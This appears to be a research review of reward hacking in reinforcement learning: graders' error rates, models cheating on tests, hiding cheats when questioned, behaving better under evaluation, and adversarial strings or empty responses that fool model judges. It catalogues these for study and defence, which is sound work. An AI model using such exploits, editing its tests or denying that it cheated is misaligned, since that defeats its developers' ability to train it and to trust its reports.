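Outside reviewers can check a company's account of its own monitoring. METR did this in October 2026 for the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low. But they thought this was mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

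That is a reason for caution about Anthropic's rates for training too, but the review did not measure any such rates. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal version of the risk report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it made no redactions and METR did not change its conclusions.

METR had broader access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each shared their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and information about how they monitored AI use inside the company. The companies could not block the final report, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between them. These terms made it easier for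 companies to take part, although readers have more difficulty learning which company had the worst problems.

OpenAI said on 18 August 2026 that it would slow its model development while it overhauled its research and training systems, as X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reported. We can't tell from the announcement how common grading errors were, though an overhaul might well reduce them. Anthropic's rates can't be assumed to apply to OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot, because each company has different environments and decides for itself what to flag. A company that flags 2% of its environments may have better environments than Anthropic or a less thorough review.

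### Cheating by finished models

Outsiders can also test finished models and count how often they cheat. In METR's frontier risk assessment, 16% of successful runs on hard tasks involved cheating, according to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), a summary of the report. This figure is closer than most test results to the share of rewards given in error, because it is a share of successful runs rather than of all attempts. If a quarter of the runs succeeded, for example, only 4% of all runs would be successes that involved cheating.

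Three months later, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic agent software. In one case, the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, the model extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR warned that its estimate of the model's abilities depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating attempts.

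More recent models have done better on the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a test by the AI safety company Gray Swan that measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The scenarios span 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The scores for the two Claude models and for Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

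| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

The seven models with the lowest cheating rates, out of 20, were all from OpenAI and Anthropic. The large differences between models are hard to dismiss, but the small ones may not mean much. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never in the other 24 would score 4%, so a single scenario could account for most of the gap between Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

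This table doesn't show that OpenAI's training rewards are the most accurate. Gray Swan's definition of cheating includes crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a large file that another team was still using. A model might do this because a grader once rewarded something similar, or because it is careless about side effects. The test also doesn't count honest mistakes that a grader would have rewarded.

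Cheating rates depend on the setting as well as the model. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents drawn from six frontier models. When the instructions stated that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Among agents that had seen a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% for agents with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the rest. A training environment could resemble any or none of these conditions.

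A model may also behave better because it detects that it is being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, agreed that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. They disagreed about whether the reason was improved training or awareness of being evaluated.

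A real drop in a model's cheating rate may not come from better graders. Anthropic found that adding environments designed to teach good behaviour can substantially reduce reward hacking, so a developer might lower the rate while leaving faulty graders elsewhere in the training mix. A developer could also repair every grader and still find that its model cheats on a test, because the model learned the habit earlier or because the test has a loophole that the training environments lacked.

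Asking a model whether it cheated is not reliable either. The AI Security Institute tested five frontier models on cybersecurity tasks in 2026. All five cheated, and most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*).

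## Why average accuracy misses the errors that training selects

Most of the error rates so far measure a grader on responses that some policy already writes. Training shifts the policy towards the responses that earn the most reward. A grader can therefore do well on typical responses and still reward a mistake that is rare at first but becomes routine a few hundred steps later.

### Two ways to weight an error

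A random audit counts each kind of error in proportion to how often it happens now. If one error affects 2% of rollouts and another affects 0.01%, the first contributes 200 times as much to the error rate. But training responds to how much more reward a behaviour earns than the policy's usual attempts, and to whether the policy can repeat it on other tasks.

Suppose that in a coding environment, the policy makes a mistake that the tests don't catch in 2% of rollouts, and edits the test script so that every test reports a pass in 0.01%. A sample of 1,000 rollouts would contain about 20 of the mistakes and probably none of the edits, so an auditor would rank the mistakes as the bigger problem. But the policy can't reliably limit its mistakes to the ones the tests miss, whereas it can edit the script every time, even on tasks it can't solve. Training could therefore favour the edits much more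 strongly, making them the bigger problem.

Rad and colleagues describe a simple kind of policy update that gives a sense of how fast this could happen:

new probability ∝ old probability × e^(step size × advantage)

with a rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. The effect is easiest to follow in *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of a behaviour's probability divided by the probability of everything else. If the edit keeps the same advantage over other behaviour, its log-odds rise by the same amount at every step. A behaviour in 1 of 10,000 rollouts starts at −9.21. If each step adds 0.05, the log-odds reach 0, which means half of all rollouts, after 9.21 / 0.05 ≈ 184 steps.

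| Training step | Share of rollouts with the edit | Chance that a random sample of 1,000 includes it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 10% |
| 50 | 0.12% | 70% |
| 100 | 1.5% | almost 100% |
| 150 | 15% | almost 100% |
| 184 | 50% | almost 100% |

An auditor who checked 1,000 rollouts before training would probably find no edits. By the 3 / n rule, finding none would only rule out rates above 0.3%, which is 30 times the actual rate. To have a 95% chance of finding an edit before training, the auditor would need to check about 30,000 rollouts. At step 100, checking 1,000 would almost certainly be enough, so repeating an audit during training can be better than doing a larger one at the start.

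The gain of 0.05 per step is an assumption, and it would not stay constant in a real run. If honest attempts succeed with probability s and the edit always succeeds, then in a large GRPO group where the edit is still rare, its advantage exceeds the average advantage of an honest attempt by

(1 − s) / √(s(1 − s)) = √((1 − s) / s)

This gap is 3 when honest attempts succeed 10% of the time, 1 when they succeed half the time and 1/3 when they succeed 90% of the time. If the gain is 0.05 at a success rate of 50%, the edit would reach half of rollouts in about 61 steps when the success rate is 10% and about 553 steps when it is 90%. As the policy gets better at the task, cheating offers less extra reward, so the danger is greatest early in training and on the hardest tasks.

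The policy also has to produce the edit before training can reinforce it. With 256 rollouts per step, a behaviour that occurs in 1 in 10,000 rollouts appears about once every 39 steps, so its early growth depends on luck.

The biggest assumption is that each update raises a behaviour's log-odds by a constant amount, which fits a version of GRPO that penalises each update for moving the policy too far. In Rad and colleagues' model of plain GRPO, the change in log-odds is also proportional to the behaviour's probability, so it is very small for rare behaviours. With the same learning rate and advantage, the edit would then need 100,000 steps or more. Real networks fit neither version exactly, because behaviours share weights and a rare behaviour can become more common when training rewards a related one.

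Experiments suggest that a few hundred steps is a plausible timescale for a policy to learn to exploit a judge's bias. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which researchers planted eight biases in model judges. The policies learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two.

### Planting errors in an exact grader

Egashira and colleagues studied which errors a policy exploits by adding them to a grader that was otherwise perfect. The task was to add and subtract decimals, so a program could check every answer. In some runs, the altered grader also rewarded any response that contained a chosen word, even if the answer was wrong. After training with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, the models solved these shares of new problems on a single attempt:

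| Grader used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Also rewards half of wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Also rewards any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Also rewards any response containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

A grader that gave random false positives at a rate of 50% did far less damage than one whose false positives were tied to the single word "python". The team reports that training can collapse completely even when the initial false positive rate is very low, so checking the graders before training could have made the "python" grader look better than the random one.

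The two words had different effects because they changed the rest of the response differently. The models put "Certainly" at the start and then mostly reasoned correctly. Accuracy stalled in that case because almost every response earned a reward, which left little to learn from. With "python", the models wrote code that looked like Python, made up its output and gave that as the answer.

To find out what makes a trigger harmful, Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with about 60 three-word phrases. For each phrase they measured how often the untrained model used it, and the average advantage of responses containing it when the exact grader scored them. A positive advantage means that responses with the phrase were more likely than average to be correct. Four of the phrases illustrate the pattern:

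| Phrase | Initial frequency | Advantage under the exact grader | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

Phrases associated with correct work became more common and caused a plateau, even when they were fairly rare at first. Phrases associated with wrong answers caused a collapse if they were common and faded if they were rare. The model rewarded for "reason step by" ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering.

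Gupta and Joshi summarise the finding by saying that damage follows the trigger's initial frequency multiplied by its advantage. This is a useful rough guide, but the product for "reason step by" is only about twice that for "let me verify", and the models ended at 2% and 89%. There seems to be a tipping point, which makes the outcome hard to predict from either number.

An analysis by Moya and colleagues may explain why the rarer harmful phrases faded. Using a simplified, continuous model of training, they worked out when the share of rewards given in error grows. Wrong rewards push the policy toward repeating the errors they reward, but only in proportion to their current share, so the push is close to zero for a rare error and strengthens as the error spreads. The share also changes as a side effect of learning the task, because an update that favours correct responses over rejected ones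 can make wrongly accepted responses more or less common relative to correct ones. Whether a rare error spreads depends almost entirely on this side effect. A phrase that accompanies good work can spread along with it, but one that accompanies bad work has to become common some other way before wrong rewards can push it much further.

The effect of a grading error also depends on how consistently the grader makes it. When the grader rewarded wrong answers containing "python" only half the time, the models did not exploit the error and learned almost as well as with the exact grader. At 80%, Qwen started to collapse but began to recover after about 100 steps. The likely reason is that solving problems correctly came to earn more reward than exploiting the error. A Qwen model trained with the exact grader gets about 86% of problems right, which is a higher success rate than the trick has at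 80%, and much higher than it has at 50%.

The most direct evidence that a grader can do better in an audit but give worse training results comes from comparing two graders that accepted near misses. One accepted answers within a certain distance on either side of the correct one. The other accepted them only on one side, so it made strictly fewer mistakes at the start. Training with the second grader gave worse results, especially for OLMo, perhaps because the model learned to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

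These experiments provide little evidence about extremely rare errors. Every phrase in the comparison appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained model's responses, so a sample of 1,000 would have contained at least 50 examples of each. An auditor would have seen the triggers easily but might not have known which one would ruin the model.

### Random errors mostly slow training down

A policy can't learn to trigger an error that strikes at random. In Rad and colleagues' theory, the effect of such errors depends mainly on Youden's index J, the grader's chance of rewarding good work minus its chance of rewarding bad work. If b is the probability of a bad response to some task, then in the simplest version of the model

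change in b ∝ −J × b²(1 − b)² / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Everything in this expression except J is positive, so the sign of J determines whether the policy improves. If J is above 0, bad responses eventually disappear, but this takes longer with a noisier grader. At J = 0.5, training takes roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect grader.

Rad and colleagues tested this by flipping test results at random while training Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the test problems. After 1,410 steps, the results were:

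| J | False positive rate | False negative rate | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

Learning changed direction at about J = 0, as predicted. But the experiments were too short to show whether the noisy runs would have caught up, and a developer with a fixed budget would have ended up with a weaker model from a noisy run.

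Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tested whether extra computing power can make up for grading errors. They trained two small Qwen models on school mathematics with grading error rates from 0% to 50% and with 8, 16 or 32 rollouts per problem. For the larger model, each doubling of the rollouts added about 3.4 percentage points of accuracy, not enough to offset heavy noise. They conclude that computing power cannot replace a good grader and that false negatives do more harm than false positives.

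The first conclusion is reasonable for budgets of that size, but it doesn't refute the theory. The training penalized drifting from the original model, and Rad and colleagues' equations predict that final accuracy depends on J when there is such a penalty. More rollouts also made up for the noise in some comparisons. A model trained with 64 rollouts and a grader with 30% errors of both kinds beat one trained with 4 rollouts and a perfect grader.

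The second conclusion is weaker. The equation that Mitsuhashi and colleagues fitted to their results implies that a grader with a 30% rate of either kind of error, and none of the other, would produce accuracy roughly 8 points higher than a perfect grader would. An equation that implies this is probably too crude to rank the two kinds of error, particularly with only one run per setting. Rad and colleagues found the opposite ranking at J = 0.3.

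Other experiments show that policies can tolerate a lot of random noise. Gupta and Joshi cite one in which researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of the training questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on a set of competition problems, compared with 75.9% without noise. The tolerance depends on the model, since Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they reversed only 30%. Another study in the survey found that random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points.

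*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) trained Qwen3 8B on short Python exercises and sometimes reversed every test result for a whole group of rollouts. With up to 20% of groups reversed, the average score stayed within 1 point of the noise-free result, although the confidence interval at 20% allowed a loss of almost 3 points. Reversing a whole group's results turns each advantage into its negative, so with 20% of groups reversed, the average training signal still has the right direction and 80% − 20% = 60% of its normal strength. Reversing the results of 10% of individual rollouts did more damage, lowering the best score from 0.900 to 0.864, though this result came from only two runs.

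Plesner and colleagues redrew the noise each time the policy returned to a task, and they note that this doesn't represent a grader that keeps making the same errors. They also tried real model judges, which predicted whether the code would pass each test. Training reached 0.871 with a judge of 30 billion parameters and 0.704 with one of 4 billion. The smaller judge could have made more errors, more exploitable errors or both, and a single run with each judge can't show which.

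### A grader's accuracy changes with the policy

Even an accurate measurement of a grader's error rate can go out of date, because training moves the policy toward responses the grader overrates. Researchers first measured this in detail with reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained others to imitate it. They then optimised policies against the imitations and checked the results with the original, which they called the gold standard.

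The policy's score from the imitation and its gold score moved apart as training went on, and the gold score eventually peaked. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) gives the formula for reinforcement learning:

gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α and β are constants that depend on the reward model's size and training data, and d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much the policy's response probabilities have changed. Setting the derivative to zero shows that the gold score peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). It falls back to its starting value when d is e (about 2.7) times larger. A reward model tested only near d = 0 would look fine. Larger policies started better and gained less from optimisation, but they did not overoptimise noticeably less.

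*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derives a newer law that includes the amount of preference data used to train the reward model. The law closely fits experiments with reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. Both teams used a model as the gold standard, so their results describe how a reward model fails to imitate another model. Human judgement could have further weaknesses that a policy might exploit.

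Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested people directly. Their evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer to a question about a long text, or ten minutes to judge a program. The team compared responses from before and after training and measured how often people accepted wrong ones:

| Task and training reward | Wrong responses accepted before training | After training |
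|---|---|---|
| Reading, with a reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, with a reward model for general chatbot responses | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, with a reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators approved more of the responses after training, but the models had barely become more accurate. Each reading question offered two answers, so an evaluator who ignored the response and guessed would have accepted about half of the wrong ones. After the model was trained, the evaluators accepted more than that. The comparison used only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it failed can't explain the increase.

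The evaluators also put as much effort into checking the trained model's work. They used the full three minutes for both sets of reading answers and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. Wrong programs from that model were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. Models that Wen and colleagues trained on actual correctness misled people much less often, so the flawed reward probably made the trained model's work more misleading. The models had only about 7 billion parameters, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors.

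Recent studies have found similar changes in automatic graders. One judge mentioned earlier, for example, missed far more of a strong model's wrong answers than of a weak model's. Gupta and Joshi describe a run that rewarded the policy for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. Over around 260 steps, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80% to 48%, while the average reward kept rising. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a medical model with a weak judge, the share of newly credited rubric criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. They found no such trend with a strong judge.

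*VeriGate* (Agrawal, 2026) used a process reward model, which scores the individual steps of a solution. These step scores rose during training, while scores from a check of the final answers stayed flat. According to Gupta and Joshi, the accuracy of one small policy trained this way fell from 71% to 31% on school mathematics. They also cite an experiment with a model judge in which 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly into empty responses that the judge accepted. A test of the judge on typical solutions would probably miss this error, because few testers would think to include an empty response.

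There is less evidence about graders that compare a response with a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi treat the idea that these graders also become less accurate during training as a hypothesis. This is because the judge that missed a strong model's errors had no reference answers, and the researchers who tested it compared separate models instead of checkpoints of one policy.

### Why a low average error guarantees little

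*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri et al., 2025) proves a theorem that explains why more testing on the same kind of data can't fully solve the problem. The theorem relates a reward model's average error on its training data to the *regret* of a policy that maximises the learned reward. Regret is how far the policy falls short of the best possible one, from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst.

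Suppose a developer accepts any reward model whose average error is at most 0.001, where an error of 1 means being wrong by the full range of the true reward. Suppose also that some bad way of responding makes up less than 0.001 of the data. A reward model could then be exactly right about everything else, give the bad responses the highest score of all, and still pass, because its average error would be below 0.001. The policy that scored best under it would be the one that gives the bad responses. Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that answers dangerous questions with a cat emoji in place of every space. Such answers would be so rare in the data that a mistake about them would hardly affect the average.

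A small enough average error does guarantee low regret if the data cover every possible response. But the required error is proportional to the probability of the rarest response in the data, and a language model can write so many different responses that this probability is practically zero.

Collecting better data doesn't necessarily help. If there are 1,000 bad ways of responding that don't overlap, then in any dataset at least one makes up no more than 0.001 of the data, so no dataset is safe at a tolerance of 0.001. Penalising the policy for moving away from a trusted starting point doesn't remove the problem either, although the bad responses then have to be rarer for the theorem to apply.

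The theorem shows that a harmful reward model can pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one. Fluri stresses that this is a worst-case analysis and that deep learning often does better than the worst case. The theorem also assumes that the policy finds the best response according to the reward model, whereas real training searches only near what the policy already does. It therefore shows only that a low average error is not enough to establish that a grader is safe to optimise.

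### Errors that never take hold

The policy never finds many of the errors it could exploit. Egashira and colleagues trained a different Qwen model, one that already followed instructions. It never wrote "python", so the error that had ruined the other models did no harm. Graders that rewarded responses of a certain length were also hard to exploit. In most of those runs, the false positive rate stayed below 30%, and training was slower but still worked.

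Models don't always tamper with their tests when they can. In an experiment by Gupta and Joshi, the policy could overwrite its own test program, but only two of eight models learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone. Gupta and Joshi also trained six models on examples of which just 1.2% contained this cheating. Two of the six began to cheat within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. A model's earlier training can thus determine whether an error in the grader matters, which is another reason the same error rate may be harmless for one model and disastrous for another.

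Other errors keep earning reward without becoming more common, as with the weak tests in Zhang's experiment. Developers who assume that every false positive will become more common could put a lot of effort into repairs that make little difference to the trained model.

For errors that the policy can't exploit, the average rate remains a useful guide to how much learning is lost. Gupta and Joshi's survey reports, for example, that a policy trained by Xu and colleagues scored 54.5 when they corrected false negatives (right answers marked wrong) and 51.8 when they didn't. The survey also reports that, in the experiment mentioned earlier that used a model's wrong answers as labels, average accuracy on five mathematics tests fell by 1.5 points when 10% of the labels were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were.

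## Searching for rare errors directly

A random audit estimates how often a grader rewards wrong work in the current policy's rollouts, but it can easily miss a rare error that training later reinforces. A developer can instead have someone deliberately search for wrong rollouts that the grader accepts, to see how easy they are to find. The search produces a list of these rollouts and a record of the effort it took to find them, but it doesn't estimate the share of rewards that are wrong.

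Effort matters because most attackers try more than once. If each try works with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent tries works is

1 − (1 − p)^k

so an attack that works 5% of the time on a single try works 40% of the time in ten. An attack rate means little unless one knows who or what was attacking and how many tries they had.

### Attacks on test suites

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) used a language model to look for patches that might pass the tests without solving the issue in 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The model received the issue, the tests that a fix must pass and the first 30 lines of the official fix, and was told not to reproduce that fix. It proposed up to three patches per task.

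A patch that passes the tests may be a real fix that the attacker found by accident. Rajan therefore compared each passing patch with the official one, first as text and then by running both on 6 to 12 inputs that another model had written. A task counted as hackable if any passing patch behaved differently from the official fix on at least one input.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, 14 tasks had a passing patch, but on three of them the only passing patches matched the official fix almost word for word, leaving 11 hackable tasks (22.4%). The first version of the audit counted all 14, which gave the 28.5% mentioned earlier. Gupta and Joshi also cite a rate of at least 25% for R2E-Gym. Rajan now gives a range of 2 to 4 out of 16 tasks (13% to 25%), because on two of the four the attacker's stated strategy matched the official fix.

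The rate also depends heavily on the attacker:

| Attacker | Hackable tasks | Hackable, with a difference on an input that the issue describes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the fix | 22.4% | 8.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the fix | 57.8% | 21.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the fix | 32.0% | 10.2% |

The figures for Sonnet 5.5 are averages of three runs. When it was given part of the fix, 35 of the 49 tasks (71%) were hackable in at least one run. The last column is the stricter measure, because a patch can differ from the official fix on some unrelated input and still be a valid solution. Sonnet 5.5 without the fix is the closest of the three to a policy in training, which isn't given the fix either. In that condition, 31% of the passing patches were the official fix, compared with 4% when the attacker was given part of it. An audit that doesn't compare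 passing patches with the official fix would therefore be wrong most often in the condition most relevant to training.

Attacks also work on newer benchmarks. The maintainers of SWE-bench Pro spent 404 engineer-hours repairing it, but Sonnet 5.5 still found 23 hackable tasks among the 100 that Rajan sampled from the repaired version. Some of the accepted patches checked for the tested inputs and handled only those. Graders for scientific tasks resisted attacks much better. An AI agent with an hour per task failed to exploit any of the 61 graders it finished attacking.

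But an attacker can miss errors that a simpler method finds. For 40 of the scientific tasks, Rajan corrupted the reference outputs in known ways, such as rescaling the values or shuffling the rows, and submitted them to the grader. Five graders accepted clearly wrong outputs, and the attacks had exposed none of these five. Attackers look for shortcuts, whereas this method finds loose tolerances and parts of the output that the grader never checks.

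Someone then has to repair the tests, and the repairs need checking too. When Rajan had a model write new tests to block the wrong patches, 61.9% of the new tests with a clear result rejected the official fix. In a run without that check, a model judge reported that 7 of 8 hackable tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one repair.

### Probing model judges

Developers can probe a model judge with responses that contain no answer. Nobody has to label these responses, because every acceptance is a false positive. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, started doing this after one of their training runs collapsed. The policy had learned to write little more than a stock opening phrase, and the judge rewarded it. They then tested a range of judges on questions from five datasets, using ten contentless responses that were blanks, punctuation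 marks or generic openings. The judges could see the reference answers.

| Judge | Accuracy on VerifyBench | Contentless responses accepted, average | Worst combination of response and dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 92.5% | 80.6% | 95.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 94.3% | 66.8% | 90.9% |
| GPT-4o | 94.2% | 14.6% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.1% | 12.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 95.0% | 12.4% | 57.7% |
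| OpenAI o1 | 95.7% | 6.0% | 37.3% |
| Master-RM-7B | 94.5% | 0.1% | 2.9% |

Qwen2.5-72B and Master-RM-7B are almost equally accurate on ordinary responses, but Qwen2.5-72B accepts two thirds of the empty ones, while Master-RM-7B accepts almost none. A developer comparing them on benchmark accuracy would not see this difference. Larger judges were not reliably less prone to this error. These models are from 2024 and 2025, so the differences between them are more informative today than their absolute error rates.

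The rates also varied by subject. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the contentless responses on a set of general questions and 28.2% on competition mathematics, so a judge needs to be tested on the tasks it will grade. Asking the judge to reason first and taking a majority vote over five attempts did not reliably lower the rates. The average rate fell from 67% to 51% for Qwen2.5-72B but rose from 13% to 40% for Qwen2.5-7B.

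Zhao and colleagues made Master-RM-7B by retraining Qwen2.5-7B on a large set of graded responses, plus 20,000 opening sentences labelled as wrong. It is encouraging that none of the ten test responses was in the training data, but they all belong to a few familiar kinds, and a policy might find other kinds.

Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, automated the search for new strings that a judge wrongly accepts as solutions. Their program takes a judge and 50 questions with reference answers. It uses the judge's own word predictions to generate strings of one to seven tokens that could plausibly begin a solution, then submits each string as a complete response. It keeps the strings that the judge accepts and ranks them by the number of questions they work on. Because the strings are fairly natural text, a policy might write them on its own.

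For 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset, at least one string on the list fooled the judge on more than 90% of the questions. This is a worst case, since a list can contain hundreds of strings and different questions may need different ones. The median string worked on only about 30% of questions. Li and colleagues also ran a more realistic test, appending the strings to genuine wrong solutions. On average, the strings then fooled a specialised judge called Omni-Judge 58% of the time, a small Llama model 28% of the time, and the Qwen and Gemma judges at most 23% of the time.

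They also retrained Omni-Judge on strings found with related models. Its acceptance rate for those strings fell from 99% to zero, but its rate for strings found with other families of models went from 30% to 32%. A developer who retested the judge only on the kind of string used to retrain it would have thought the problem was solved. Balancing the training data across nine classes of string lowered the acceptance rate for strings from other families to 10%. The judge retrained this way accepted 12% of almost 4,000 strings from a new search.

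Retraining a judge to be more accurate can make it easier to fool. *Pitfalls of Rule- and Model-based Verifiers* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of their study of answer checkers, tested judges with 13 classes of probe. Training a small judge to grade mathematics improved its precision and recall but raised its acceptance of one class of misleading prefix from 22% to 35%. The most robust judges tested gave a verdict without writing out any reasoning and accepted about 1% or less of the probes in every class reported.

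### Tasks with no honest solution

If nobody can solve a task honestly, any reward for it is an error. A developer can make such a task by changing a test so that it contradicts the instructions. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) does this to coding tasks and counts every pass as cheating. Frontier models cheated frequently, and stronger models generally cheated more.

The method needs no second grader, only confidence that the task is impossible. But it measures something narrower than the false positive rate. On an impossible task, a model can earn a reward only by cheating, whereas on most training tasks honest work earns a reward at least some of the time. The method also misses honest mistakes that a lenient test accepts, because an impossible task has no honest way to pass.

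Impossible tasks are risky to use as ordinary training tasks. If only one rollout in a group cheats successfully, GRPO reinforces it especially strongly. A developer who wants to use these tasks to detect cheating during training should record the passes without rewarding them.

Some training sets contain impossible tasks by accident. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on reinforcement learning with collective rewards, found tasks in R2E-Gym that had no problem statement. In another public collection, Rajan found two tasks whose tests checked only unrelated changes, so a patch could ignore the issue and still earn the full reward.

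### Why an attack rate is not an error rate

A judge's attack rate can fail to predict whether training against it will collapse, as Li and colleagues found when they trained a very small policy on mathematics problems with the same judges. Their strings had fooled Omni-Judge on at least 96% of questions in three mathematics datasets, yet training with it did not collapse, because the policy never found the strings. The same strings almost never fooled another judge, general-verifier, on mathematics, but all five training runs with it collapsed. When a solution stopped before reaching an answer, general-verifier made up the missing answer and marked the solution correct.

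Runs with a third judge, Qwen3-30B, had collapsed mostly into empty responses. The search had not tried an empty response, since its strings were at least one token long. Retraining this judge on the discovered strings still prevented collapse in all ten repeated runs and cut the average number of false positives per run from 655 to 42, out of 8,000 responses. So a search can lead to a useful repair even when it misses the error that the policy would have found.

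For code, Rajan's results allow a direct comparison between attacks and the patches that models submit when nobody has asked them to cheat:

| | Tasks where an attack worked | Accepted patches judged wrong |
|---|---|---|
| R2E-Gym | 13–25% (2–4 of 16) | 5.4% (26 of 485) |
| DeepSWE | 8.0% (9 of 112) | 0.9% (12 of 1,344) |

The R2E-Gym patches came from rollouts that developers had used to train a coding agent, so 5.4% is close to the share of rewards given in training that were wrong. Rajan found error rates of 6.9% in a second training set and 2.3% in a third. Models made all of these judgements, and a second model's review of the 6.9% figure would support any rate from 6.4% to 10.5%. The DeepSWE figure is even less certain. To count a pass as wrong, Rajan required three model verdicts and a difference on a stated requirement, and acknowledges that another audit, TestJack, rejected 43.5%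 of passing DeepSWE runs under different rules.

An attack rate is not an upper bound either. The rate on SWE-bench Verified more than doubled when Rajan switched to a stronger attacker, and a policy gets far more tries in training than any attacker had here. Even if an attacker fools none of 61 graders, its success rate on similar tasks could still be as high as 5% by the 3 / n rule.

### Choosing which rollouts to read

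Attackers invent rollouts that get the wrong reward, but auditors can also look for such rollouts among those the policy has already produced. Auditors can't tell from the training record which rewards are wrong, so they look for rollouts worth a trusted check.

A sudden rise in reward can be a sign that the reward is wrong. In one of Huang and colleagues' runs, the training reward jumped at around step 450. They sampled 1,000 training questions at each saved checkpoint, had GPT-4o grade the policy's new responses, and found that the rewards based on GPT-4o's grades had not risen with the training reward. The policy had started writing single symbols and long stretches of gibberish. A gradual rise would have been harder to notice, and a legitimate breakthrough can also raise the reward quickly.

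Disagreement between graders is another clue that a reward may be wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which most of the responses that graders disagreed about were incorrect. Checking only disagreements misses the errors that graders share, and model judges often share errors.

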